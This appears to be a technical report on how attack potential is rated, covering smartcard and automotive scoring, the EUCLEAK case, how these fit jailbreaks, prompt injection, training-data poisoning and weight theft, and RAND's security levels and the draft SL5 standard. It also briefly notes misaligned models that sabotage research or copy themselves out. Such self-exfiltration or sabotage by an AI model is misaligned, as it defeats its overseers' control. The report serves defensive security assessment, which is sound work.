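The electromagnetic fault receives all four ratings, although the component is the same throughout. Its score falls by 16 points between the first attacker and a follower with equal access, entirely because elapsed time drops from "up to six months" to "up to one week". Both attackers have to be experts, because even the follower must search for the right position and timing on each new target. The scores for the voltage fault and the power analysis each fall by 6 points, 3 for time and 3 for expertise. Reading data through an open port was already so easy that publication lowers the score by only 1 point.

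The size of the largest shift depends on the 17 points for "up to six months", and published accounts differ on that number. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, give 10, but they do so in a walk-through of EVITA, an older method from a research project, and cite the general Common Criteria methodology for the figure. Breier and Hou take 17 from the annex of ISO/SAE 21434 itself, so 17 is the better-supported value for the automotive standard. With 10 points, the first attacker's total would be 20 instead of 27, and the shift would be 9 points and span only three of the four ratings.

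Breier and Hou chose the factor levels based on published attacks. They acknowledge that other analysts might choose differently, and they haven't measured how far analysts would agree. Their main finding is still fairly robust because it comes from the part of the scale where points rise steeply with time. An attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more for time than one that takes four. An AI tool that cut a first attacker's work from five months to three weeks would therefore remove 13 points, even if nobody published anything.

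The smartcard rules reduce this effect by adding together the scores for the identification and exploitation phases. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate these phases, so an analyst must choose which attacker to rate, and that choice can affect the rating more than everything known about the component. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower unless evidence shows that the early work has to be repeated for every unit. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so an attack method has plenty of time to spread. Breier and Hou also recommend reopening an assessment whenever somebody publishes an attack on a related component, and not counting a component's resistance in the rating until the manufacturer has evidence of it.

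### How the EU scheme keeps certificates current

An EU certificate can last up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. The rating behind it reflects what evaluators knew about attacks when they finished their work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for handling what they learn later, and has applied since 27 February 2025.

The certification body can have an unchanged product re-assessed if attackers have improved. The certificate holder may request this to confirm that the product resists current attacks, and the certification body may also start a review for other justified reasons. The original laboratory reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. Under the amendment the European Commission adopted in December 2025, if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or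 issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. A re-assessment uses the rating documents in force when it begins, so the product may be rated with a stricter table than before.

The re-assessment rules don't set a regular interval. National authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates each year, choosing them by risk, and the certification body re-assesses those products if the authority asks. At the minimum rate, with no product sampled twice, that would cover about a fifth of certificates in five years. Most products could go those five years without a re-assessment unless the holder wants one or a specific vulnerability turns up.

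A specific vulnerability triggers a different procedure. The holder has to record any potential vulnerability it learns of and analyse the impact, which includes calculating the attack potential where applicable. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the attack takes more effort than the certificate covers, the vulnerability is residual. The certificate stands, and the holder monitors the weakness in case changes in the product's surroundings make it exploitable.
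- If the attack takes less effort than that and the holder can fix the weakness, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

The certification body can suspend a certificate while the holder works on a remedy. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. The certificate remains valid during that time, but the holder has to tell its customers about the suspension.

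The holder has a conflict of interest because it makes the first calculation and stands to lose the certificate. It has to send a report only if its own analysis finds a likely effect on the product's conformity. If it overestimates the effort an attack requires, the certification body might not learn of the weakness, although that body can ask to see the holder's information. Residual vulnerabilities need particular care if AI tools reduce attackers' effort, because the certificate stands only as long as exploiting them remains hard enough.

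The workload is another difficulty. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, point out in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, so even a security patch formally affects it. They count about 40,700 vulnerabilities published in 2024 and say that analysing each one that might apply to a certified product is slow and costly. They propose estimating attack potential automatically from the CVSS score that most published vulnerabilities already have.

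That could save a lot of work on software. Their approach also uses the part of CVSS that changes over time, for instance when someone releases an easy-to-use attack kit. The approach looks less suitable for chips, because Breier and Hou's calculation shows that CVSS exploitability scores differ little between physical attacks.

### EUCLEAK: a weakness that about 80 evaluations missed

All these procedures depend on somebody noticing the weakness. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on chips that use a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips. Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to online accounts. The attack recovers a secret signing key, which an attacker can use to make a working clone of the device. Infineon's security chips for computers have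 the same weakness.

The flaw had been in the library for 14 years. NinjaLab counted about 80 evaluations of the chips and the flawed part of the library from 2010 to 2024, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, and slightly fewer than 30 rounds of certificate maintenance. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes these figures.

Roche told the companies well before he published. SC Media reported that disclosure began on 19 April 2024 and that Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had implemented and tested a patch. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already released firmware on 6 May that replaced Infineon's library with its own. On 3 September, Yubico issued a statement describing the flaw as a side-channel vulnerability in Infineon's implementation of the signature algorithm. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Yubico acknowledged the vulnerability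 in a public advisory. Keys with firmware older than version 5.7 remain affected, and Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* calls the flaw unfixable.

The attack requires a few minutes of physical access to the device, custom software and technical skill. Roche's equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology, which is far less than the €200,000 at which the smartcard rules class a single instrument as bespoke. NinjaLab still advises people to use an affected key rather than none, because these devices are mainly meant to stop phishing, which attackers carry out remotely.

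A product certified at AVA_VAN.5 may still have weaknesses that take effort beyond the High range to exploit, so a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the certificates were wrong. EUCLEAK does expose a failure in the search for attacks. Evaluators can score only the attacks they find, and careful scoring doesn't help if they miss an easier one. The reader who quoted NinjaLab's figures thought the case undermined trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon. Another replied that attacks only get better with time, which is a fair defence of the evaluations in 2010 but a weaker one of those in the early 2020s.

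The library may also have received less scrutiny than one would expect from 80 evaluations. Laboratories can reuse earlier results that still apply, and an evaluation of an application on a certified chip relies on the chip's existing certificate, so some of the 80 evaluations may not have tested the library again. An AI tool that helps outsiders examine old, widely trusted code could uncover an easier attack that no laboratory has rated, and that could lower a product's rating further than a faster version of a known attack would.

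When NinjaLab published its account of the flaw, Infineon had patched its library, but to NinjaLab's knowledge the patched version had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation. If so, customers who needed a certified library had only the version with the known weakness.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) says that the security company NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate EUCLEAK. The company's engineers started from Roche's research, published only months earlier, so they were already in the position of Breier and Hou's follower.

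## Where the method fits software and AI systems, and where it does not

The smartcard rules suit attacks like EUCLEAK, in which somebody holds a device, measures it and recovers a key. Most attacks on software and AI systems do not work this way. In slides for GlobalPlatform dated May 2026, O'Donoghue describes where the smartcard table is a poor fit. He finds its focus on smartcards unsurprising, but says people apply it to products it was never meant for because few other methods have gained acceptance. His main concern is trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that keep secrets away from the rest of a phone's software.

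O'Donoghue doesn't discuss attacks on AI models. Whether his criticisms carry over to them depends on what the attackers are after:

- A *hosted model* runs on the developer's servers, and people send it requests over the internet. Attackers want dangerous help from it despite its safeguards.
- *Downloadable weights* are files that the developer has released to the public. Attackers already have the model and want to remove its safeguards.
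- A *developer's network* holds weights that the developer has not released. Attackers want to steal them.

The verdicts in this table are inferences from O'Donoghue's reasons.

| Criticism of the smartcard table | Hosted model | Downloadable weights | Developer's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| It centres on physical attacks | Holds | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| It suits products that share secret keys | Holds in part | Does not hold | Does not hold |
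| It suits products that rarely change | Holds | Does not hold | Holds |
| It hardly considers attacks in several stages | Holds in part | Mostly does not hold | Holds |

### Physical access

Smartcard evaluators concentrate on physical attacks, especially fault attacks, because the software on a card is simple. O'Donoghue argues that remote attacks are generally of much greater interest for connected devices. Much of the access score is meaningless for remote attacks, because the number of samples matters mainly for attacks that destroy chips, and a remote attacker doesn't need to remove a chip's package.

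A hosted model has no samples to count, and attackers are limited instead by how many accounts they can open, how many requests they can send, and how soon the developer notices them. The general methodology's window of opportunity factor can at least represent these limits, but the smartcard table can't, because evaluators assume unlimited time with the chip.

That assumption is correct for downloadable weights. Anyone can study the file indefinitely, and extra copies cost nothing, so access would score 0 for every attack. The factor is still valid, but it no longer distinguishes one attack from another. The FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* makes the related point that attackers who can change the weights directly can remove any guardrails.

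Attacks on a developer's network are also mostly remote, but someone could still enter a data centre or tamper with a server. The smartcard rules suit the chips that protect keys inside those servers.

### Shared keys and attacks that scale

Smartcards often protect a secret key that many cards share, so losing it is catastrophic for a whole class of devices. Many connected devices instead have their own identity and use public-key cryptography, so an attacker who extracts one device's key breaks only that device. O'Donoghue adds that the loss becomes catastrophic if attackers find an easy way to recover other devices' keys. The important measure for such products is therefore the effort per additional device. The smartcard rules score that effort as exploitation, but add it to the effort of finding the attack.

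A model's weights are more like the shared key than the individual one. Every copy is identical, so a thief needs to steal only one. The developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a card. Similarly, once somebody publishes a copy of downloadable weights with the safeguards removed, everyone else only has to download it.

The smartcard assumption therefore fits both cases. But as with an extracted master key, only identification would add points, so under the existing thresholds, protection for weights could hardly ever be rated High unless evaluators judged every attack impractical.

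A hosted model falls between these cases. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, might work for a single question or for nearly all of them. The more questions it works for, the more it resembles a master key. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that scores breadth separately from how much effort the technique takes to use.

### Products that change after the rating

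Smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update once they are in use. Manufacturers patch connected devices regularly, so a device's rating may describe a version few people still run.

This criticism applies strongly to hosted models, because the developer can change a filter or replace the whole model without users doing anything. The "not practical" category in the smartcard rules could reflect this, because a jailbreak that takes three weeks to develop would be useless against a developer who reliably closed such gaps every week.

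Developers respond unevenly to reported jailbreaks, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A rating that gave credit for quick patches would have to assess the developer's habits as well as the model. Treating a patched attack as worthless would also be risky, since attackers can reuse much of what they learned from it.

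Downloadable weights are at the other extreme, because the developer can release a safer version but people who have the old one can keep using it. This makes them even harder to replace than smartcards, which operators normally replace within a few years. Attackers can use every later tool and technique on the same file, so its resistance to attack can only fall.

A developer's network changes constantly as people join and leave, administrators adjust settings and suppliers issue patches. Some of these changes open or close easy routes for an attacker, so a rating made in March may be a poor guide to the network in June.

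### Attacks in several stages

O'Donoghue's remaining criticism is that the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. His example is a published attack on a phone processor's trusted execution environment, which used four vulnerabilities. He gives each vulnerability on its own only 6 to 8 points for identification. The attackers needed at most a week or a month for each, one expert, one sample and standard equipment. Under the current values, those levels add up to 8 or 9 points, so his range looks slightly low, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

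He gives no total for the whole chain. Under the rules, evaluators score the whole attack once, so they can't add the four scores, which would give 24 to 32 points, anywhere from Enhanced-Basic to High. The expert, the sample and the equipment therefore add no more points for four vulnerabilities than for one. Only the time increases, and it can score at most 6 points in identification. Adding the scores would exaggerate the effort, but scoring the chain once gives very little credit for finding three more flaws that work together.

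The hard part of a remote attack seems to be finding vulnerabilities that work together. Successful remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare outside the laboratory, and O'Donoghue notes that almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities. Most vulnerabilities are unusable, because attackers who can't control what the processor is running are likely to cause only a crash, which reveals nothing. His example assumes that the attackers have already taken over another program on the phone through a separate weakness. A rating that leaves out that step understates what a remote attacker has to do.

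The criticism applies fully to a developer's network, where thieves would typically have to get in, gain further privileges, find the weights and copy them out unnoticed. It matters much less for downloadable weights, because an attacker can often remove the safeguards in one procedure on a private computer.

A single message may be enough to defeat a hosted model, but chains of attack steps become important when the model is part of a larger system. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyses attacks meant to interfere with medical procedures through a system built on a language model. It divides them into five branches, including tampering with the model and prompt injection, in which attackers put hostile instructions into the text the model reads. To do this, they must first gain control of a channel to the model and then deliver the instructions. The analysis records the order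 of these steps, which a single attack-potential score does not. But it takes its numbers from the exploitability part of CVSS, using known vulnerabilities as stand-ins for the steps, so each result depends on how well the stand-in was chosen.

### Proposed levels for software attacks

GlobalPlatform's attack experts are working on a way to rate software attacks more meaningfully. O'Donoghue's slides outline three levels of resistance but don't yet assign points to them.

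| Level of attack | Expertise on the target | Time | Typical tools | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Limited | Public tools and scripts | Obvious ones, such as simple memory errors |
| Medium | Significant | Limited | Home-made or adapted tools | Those that require a good understanding of the implementation |
| Advanced | High | Significant | Tools developed with more time and expertise | Those that require a deep understanding of the implementation |

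These levels depend mostly on time and expertise, so any AI tool that reduces both would affect them. O'Donoghue also divides expertise into general skill at analysing software and experience with a particular developer's products. He treats knowledge of the target separately, as concerning only what information is available. Dividing expertise this way is useful when rating attackers who use AI, because a tool might supply the general skill long before it could replace years of experience with one company's designs.

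He does not settle whether the rating should include the conditions an attack needs. Some conditions, such as special privileges, affect how easy the attack is, while others, such as a victim having to open a file, affect how likely it is. Attack potential leaves out likelihood, so the second kind fits it poorly, even though those conditions make a large difference to remote attacks.

### How far raters agree

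Even where the factors fit, analysts may interpret them differently. The best evidence comes from the car industry. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes the first months of applying ISO/SAE 21434 at a company that supplies carmakers directly. It lists the difficulty of rating attacks realistically and consistently as a limitation. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the points method gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and analysts interpreted the "window of opportunity" factor very differently.

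Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, object that such ratings usually rest on subjective expert opinion, and that data on past incidents is not readily available. They propose simulating the window of opportunity instead. Their case study simulates one attacker trying to reach one target over Bluetooth on different British motorways, and produces a probability that the attack succeeds. Other analysts could repeat the calculation, which is an advantage, but it covers a narrow situation. It also changes what the factor means, because Kamtam and colleagues treat the window as a sign of how likely an attack is, whereas the Common Criteria methodology treats it as part of the effort. Some of the disagreement between analysts may come from confusing these two meanings.

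The choice of method adds more variation. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, doubt that the rating approaches the automotive standard allows would all give the same values. Researchers also make different assumptions about the attacker. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on the camera systems of self-driving vehicles and found such differences among many of the attacks. The assumptions affected both how feasible the attacks looked and how much harm they could do, so Kühr and colleagues reclassified all the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434.

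Similar disagreements seem likely for hosted AI models. One analyst could take the window of opportunity to mean the time before the developer closes an account, another the number of requests allowed, and a third the days until the next patch. All three readings are reasonable, and they could lead to very different scores.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, raise a deeper objection. They tried to measure the effort of attacking a machine-learning model directly and concluded that they couldn't express it as a single value. Their target was a neural network that recognises German road signs. In the attack, they altered half of the training images so that the network would learn to misread signs, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They reported the effort as three separate measures:

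- 21 steps, made up of 10 for what the attacker has to know, 6 for reaching the goal and 5 for targeting particular labels
- 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to train the network and carry out the attack
- 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8,138 megabytes of graphics memory

They scored the damage separately from the effort, at 4.62. That figure is hard to reproduce, because inverting and adding the four measures as they describe gives only 3.89. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion about effort. They concluded that no consistent metric exists for combining seconds, hardware and steps, and that they had no comparable data from other attacks.

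A single score may still be possible. The smartcard table produces one by having experts decide how many points a month or an oscilloscope is worth. But Schröder and Breier show that nobody has measured how such factors trade off against each other in attacks on machine learning, so any points would rest on judgement alone, without the decades of agreed examples that smartcard evaluators can draw on.

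The paper's case study is also limited to one attack on one undefended network. The 17 minutes are computing time, not the working time that evaluators score, and the attack came from an existing software toolbox. The paper has no separate measure of access, although getting the chance to alter half of a carmaker's training data might well be the hardest part of the attack.

### General vulnerability scores for language models

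Security teams usually grade software weaknesses with general vulnerability scores, and researchers have tried these on language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, data extraction and poisoned training data. They used four scoring systems: CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and the Risk Rating from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Three language models of the time, including GPT-4o, proposed the scores, and the researchers averaged them and checked the models' reasoning.

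The scores barely differed between attacks. Under DREAD, nearly all the attacks got 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 for damage, and 5 or 6 for how easy the weakness was to discover. Under SSVC, all eight extraction attacks received the most urgent rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors, especially those with fixed sets of values, are inadequate for such attacks.

Part of this uniformity may come from the raters. Averaging three models' answers and rounding to the nearest whole number pulls scores towards the middle. No panel of human experts scored the same 56 attacks. The researchers compared the models' scores with official ones for nine older software vulnerabilities and found few differences, but those vulnerabilities were already public, so the official scores may have been in the models' training data.

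For CVSS, though, the scale itself explains much of the result. All 16 of the study's attacks that extract data or reveal what a model was trained on work over the network, need no privileges and don't depend on another user. They can therefore differ in exploitability only by attack complexity, which has two levels. The formula that the automotive standard borrows from CVSS gives every simple attack of this kind an exploitability of 3.89 and every complex one 2.22. The 16 attacks received only two overall scores, 6.8 and 8.6. Attacks on hosted models therefore cluster together as physical attacks on chips do, but higher on the exploitability scale, and readers can't tell from the score in either case whether an attack took an afternoon or a year.

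Later work supports this. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored the threats with CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's method. Many threats received the same severity rating, and most forms of jailbreak had the same values for both impact and ease of exploitation. OWASP's ratings were usually higher than CVSS's, and six threats were critical under OWASP but none were under CVSS.

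*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports a different problem with skills, the add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. CVSS 4.0 did separate the types of flaw, with average scores out of 10 of 4.54 for flaws that poison an agent's memory, 2.30 for supply-chain flaws and 1.84 for flaws that expose data. But a language model acting as judge still found the low-scoring types suspicious, because they did harm through instructions or through components loaded while the agent was running. Either CVSS or the judge could be wrong. One of the five dimensions proposed alongside CVSS varied little across all types of malicious flaw, from 2.00 to 2.19 on a three-point scale.

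Version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, published in March 2026, adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score using ten factors. Assessors give an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each factor, such as whether it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can modify itself. OWASP's reasoning is that an agent can chain vulnerabilities together by itself and carry a flaw from one system into another. The factors therefore cover how much worse an agent could make a weakness, but not how hard an attacker has to work.

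OWASP also argues that assessors need to consider probability, because an agent may respond differently to the same input and a vulnerability may trigger only some of the time. Attack potential can partly account for this, as it does for unreliable attacks on chips, because an attack that works on an agent once in fifty tries would take more time than one that always works. However, fifty automated tries may take only minutes.

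### Biometric recognition: AI that laboratories already rate

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's BSI, explained in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* why neural networks are hard to evaluate like ordinary IT products. A network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write directly, so people usually can't tell why it gives a particular answer, and formal verification is at least extremely difficult. Berghoff and his co-authors concluded that such systems need new evaluation methods. One application they mention is biometric identification, where laboratories already have a way to use attack potential with systems that only work most of the time.

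In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a silicone mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test defences against these attacks. Testers group fakes of the same kind into a "species" and present each species many times. If the system accepts *k* out of *N* attempts as a real person, the error rate for that species is *k* / *N*. For a given level of attack potential, the laboratory reports the highest error rate among the species that require no more effort than that level, because the outcome depends on the attacker's best option, as it does with smartcards. If a system accepts 1% of printed photos and 12% of paper masks, and both are within the level, the result is 12%.

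ISO/IEC 19989, published in 2020, brings these tests into Common Criteria evaluations. Besides the usual factors, evaluators must consider how an attacker would obtain the victim's biometric characteristic. Faces are easy to find on social media, unlike finger vein patterns.

The biometric approach considers how much effort a fake takes separately from how often it works. Chip evaluators can usually merge the two, because an attacker who recovers a key has succeeded completely. The biometric approach looks like the better precedent for a language model whose safeguards fail on some attempts and hold on others.

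Injection attacks, in which attackers bypass the camera and feed a false image or video straight into the software, need different tests. They are a particular risk when people prove their identity remotely, because the attackers control the phone or computer. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers these attacks and distinguishes the fake material from the method of injecting it. An attacker needs both, so a fair estimate of effort has to include them.

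BSI's public guidance on deepfakes states that AI methods now let people produce high-quality forgeries with comparatively little effort and expertise, whereas manipulating video used to be very laborious. In attack potential terms, this lowers the time and expertise needed, but BSI's statement is a general assessment, not a revised rating. ENISA's 2024 guidance on remote identity proofing also treats deepfakes and injection as serious threats, and the US standards agency NIST added controls against injected and forged media to its digital identity guidelines in 2025.

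How much an AI tool lowers an attack's rating depends on which part of the attack was difficult. A deepfake tool may remove most of the effort if the hard part was making a convincing moving face, but a better deepfake doesn't help much if the hard part is getting the video past an app that checks whether its input comes from a real camera. An attacker who plays the deepfake on a screen held up to the camera still has to get past the system's defences against screens.

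## Security levels for AI developers and the attackers they assume

Someone who wants to steal a model's weights might bribe an employee, break into an office or tamper with a supplier's software. A table designed for chips doesn't fit any of these attacks well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced a scale for this kind of theft, and developers and standards writers have since borrowed its terms. The scale has five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, and five security levels. Each level should stop the class with the same number.

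### The five classes and the levels that should stop them

This table gives the definitions that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats unchanged from RAND's earlier report. Budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People and skill | Time and budget | Infrastructure and prior access | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days, $1,000 | None | SL1 can likely stop these attempts |
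| OC2 | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks, $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure, but no access to the organisation | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
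| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources | SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

Many hobbyists fall into OC1, and many individual professional hackers fall into OC2. OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorists. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

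Each class covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team in its definition. RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum. Names such as "cybercrime syndicates" are only examples, and the definition takes precedence if a name conflicts with it.

Insiders differ from the other attackers in OC3. A disgruntled senior researcher, for example, may have no budget but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal groups because a developer has to invest about the same amount to stop either, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

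RAND's assurances are weaker for the higher levels. It says only that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most operations by the most capable states. RAND also warns that its analysis mostly assumes foreign spies working in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect for developers in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against local organisations.

### How experts rated the attacks

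To decide which protections belong at each level, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that directly help someone reach and copy the weights. The list includes unpatched software, stolen passwords, extortion, eavesdropping and military takeover. The researchers included a technique if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

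The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security in government and six in industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

A score is roughly the chance that the most capable attackers in the class could carry out the attack in a single operation. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attackers closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks. The scores therefore don't give the chance of stealing a model, which depends on how well attackers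 can combine several techniques.

The published scores represent what the researchers call a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The researchers settled on the scores after several rounds of comments and some in-person workshops, and they disregarded claims that known attacks had already disproved.

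The researchers then assigned each defence against a particular vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only the top two levels include defences against them. The researchers adjusted the lists in further discussions with experts, partly because several layers of defence may be needed where one could fail.

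The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about spying, physical attacks and supply chain attacks. RAND also gives good reasons to suspect that the scores for states are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of state attacks they know about never become public, so estimates based on detected cases will understate what states can do.

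### What the 2026 report kept and changed

RAND's follow-up, published on 20 July 2026, covers algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An insight may leak in a short conversation or from a screen glimpsed on a train, whereas stealing a frontier model's weights requires copying terabytes of data.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker, the five levels and the nine categories of attack. They gave insights their own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the original levels, as applied to weights, WSL1 to WSL5. Each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds to them. A developer may still choose different targets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

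Their list has 44 vectors. Six are specific to insights:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- risks from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

However, the other 38 differ somewhat from the original 38. For example, the list no longer has separate vectors for password cracking and model distillation, and it adds one for leaks through AI coding assistants.

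The method of rating also changed slightly. Twenty experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. Comparing attackers' capability with the strength of the defences showed where a draft level was too weak or unnecessarily strict.

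The experts considered several attacks feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and social engineering. These attacks require little skill and succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. AI tools may therefore not change their feasibility much, but could let one person try them against many more targets.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, such as encrypting disks and sharing research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal classification of documents, divided networks and a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4, developers isolate the networks they use for sensitive work and shield rooms against radio signals. At ISL5, they ban remote work on the most sensitive insights and provide living quarters on site. Traditional cybersecurity experts sometimes questioned whether the advanced physical measures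 were worth the cost, but intelligence experts mostly thought them essential against states.

### How the scale compares with attack potential

RAND describes an attacker and asks which defences would suffice. Laboratories that rate attack potential start with an attack and ask how much effort it takes, so that a buyer can judge who could carry it out. The two methods use similar factors, but one can't simply be converted into the other.

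| Factor in attack potential | What smartcard evaluators score | Closest element of RAND's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the attack takes, with a top band of more than four months | How long the operation lasts, from days to years |
| Expertise | The least skill that would be enough, from layman upwards | The team's skill, up to expertise years ahead of public knowledge |
| Knowledge of the product | How closely the developer guards the information the attack needs | No separate element, although an insider's access may include it |
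| Access | How many samples the attack needs | Whether the attackers already have access to the organisation |
| Equipment | Mainly the price of each instrument | The budget for the operation, plus existing infrastructure |

The smartcard table leaves out the number of attackers, so ten experts in the same field score the same as one. RAND treats that number as one of the main differences between a criminal group and a state.

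RAND also considers capabilities that chip evaluators can mostly ignore. States can intercept communications, give their agents legal cover or send soldiers, and insiders can walk into the building. The smartcard rules cover insiders only indirectly, for example through the points for protected design information and restricted test samples.

Attack potential scores each factor separately and adds the points, so it can rate an unusual combination, such as an attack that takes a lone expert six months with very expensive equipment. RAND's scale instead describes five classes of attacker, and this expert fits none of them well. RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adapt their defences where the threat differs, so two developers could reasonably classify the same attacker differently.

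No accredited laboratory tests whether a developer has reached a given security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked specifications for realistic attack exercises, calibrated to particular adversaries, as the second most cost-effective area to work on. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such exercises and audits, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

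The last major difference is that RAND's classes do not separate the cost of identification from the cost of exploitation. Their budgets cover only the specific operation, and whatever the attackers built earlier counts as existing infrastructure. In RAND's example, a vulnerability in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one and can use it repeatedly pays far less than that for its next operation. OC4's $10 million budget therefore understates the full cost of developing and carrying out such an attack.

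### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Its writers published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, and that AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches it.

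The standard describes its attackers in almost the same words as RAND's OC5, with 1,000 people, years of work and budgets of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues do not say that these attackers have AI tools. Their threat model treats AI mainly as "a distinct form of insider threat", in which misaligned or compromised models try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They include no measures specifically against misaligned models in the draft, but say that defences against states overlap substantially with what developers would need against such models.

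The standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Developers would keep the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, run only approved and signed code there, and work with chipmakers on security features that don't yet exist in commercial AI chips. Two people with the highest private clearance would have to be in the most secure areas at all times.

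One of these measures, hardware at the edge of each enclave that limits how much data can leave per second, should hold up unusually well against attackers with AI tools. If the limit were one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about 93 days, and faster hacking alone wouldn't shorten that. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, and the defence works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave. Attackers could also look for a way around the hardware.

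### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to

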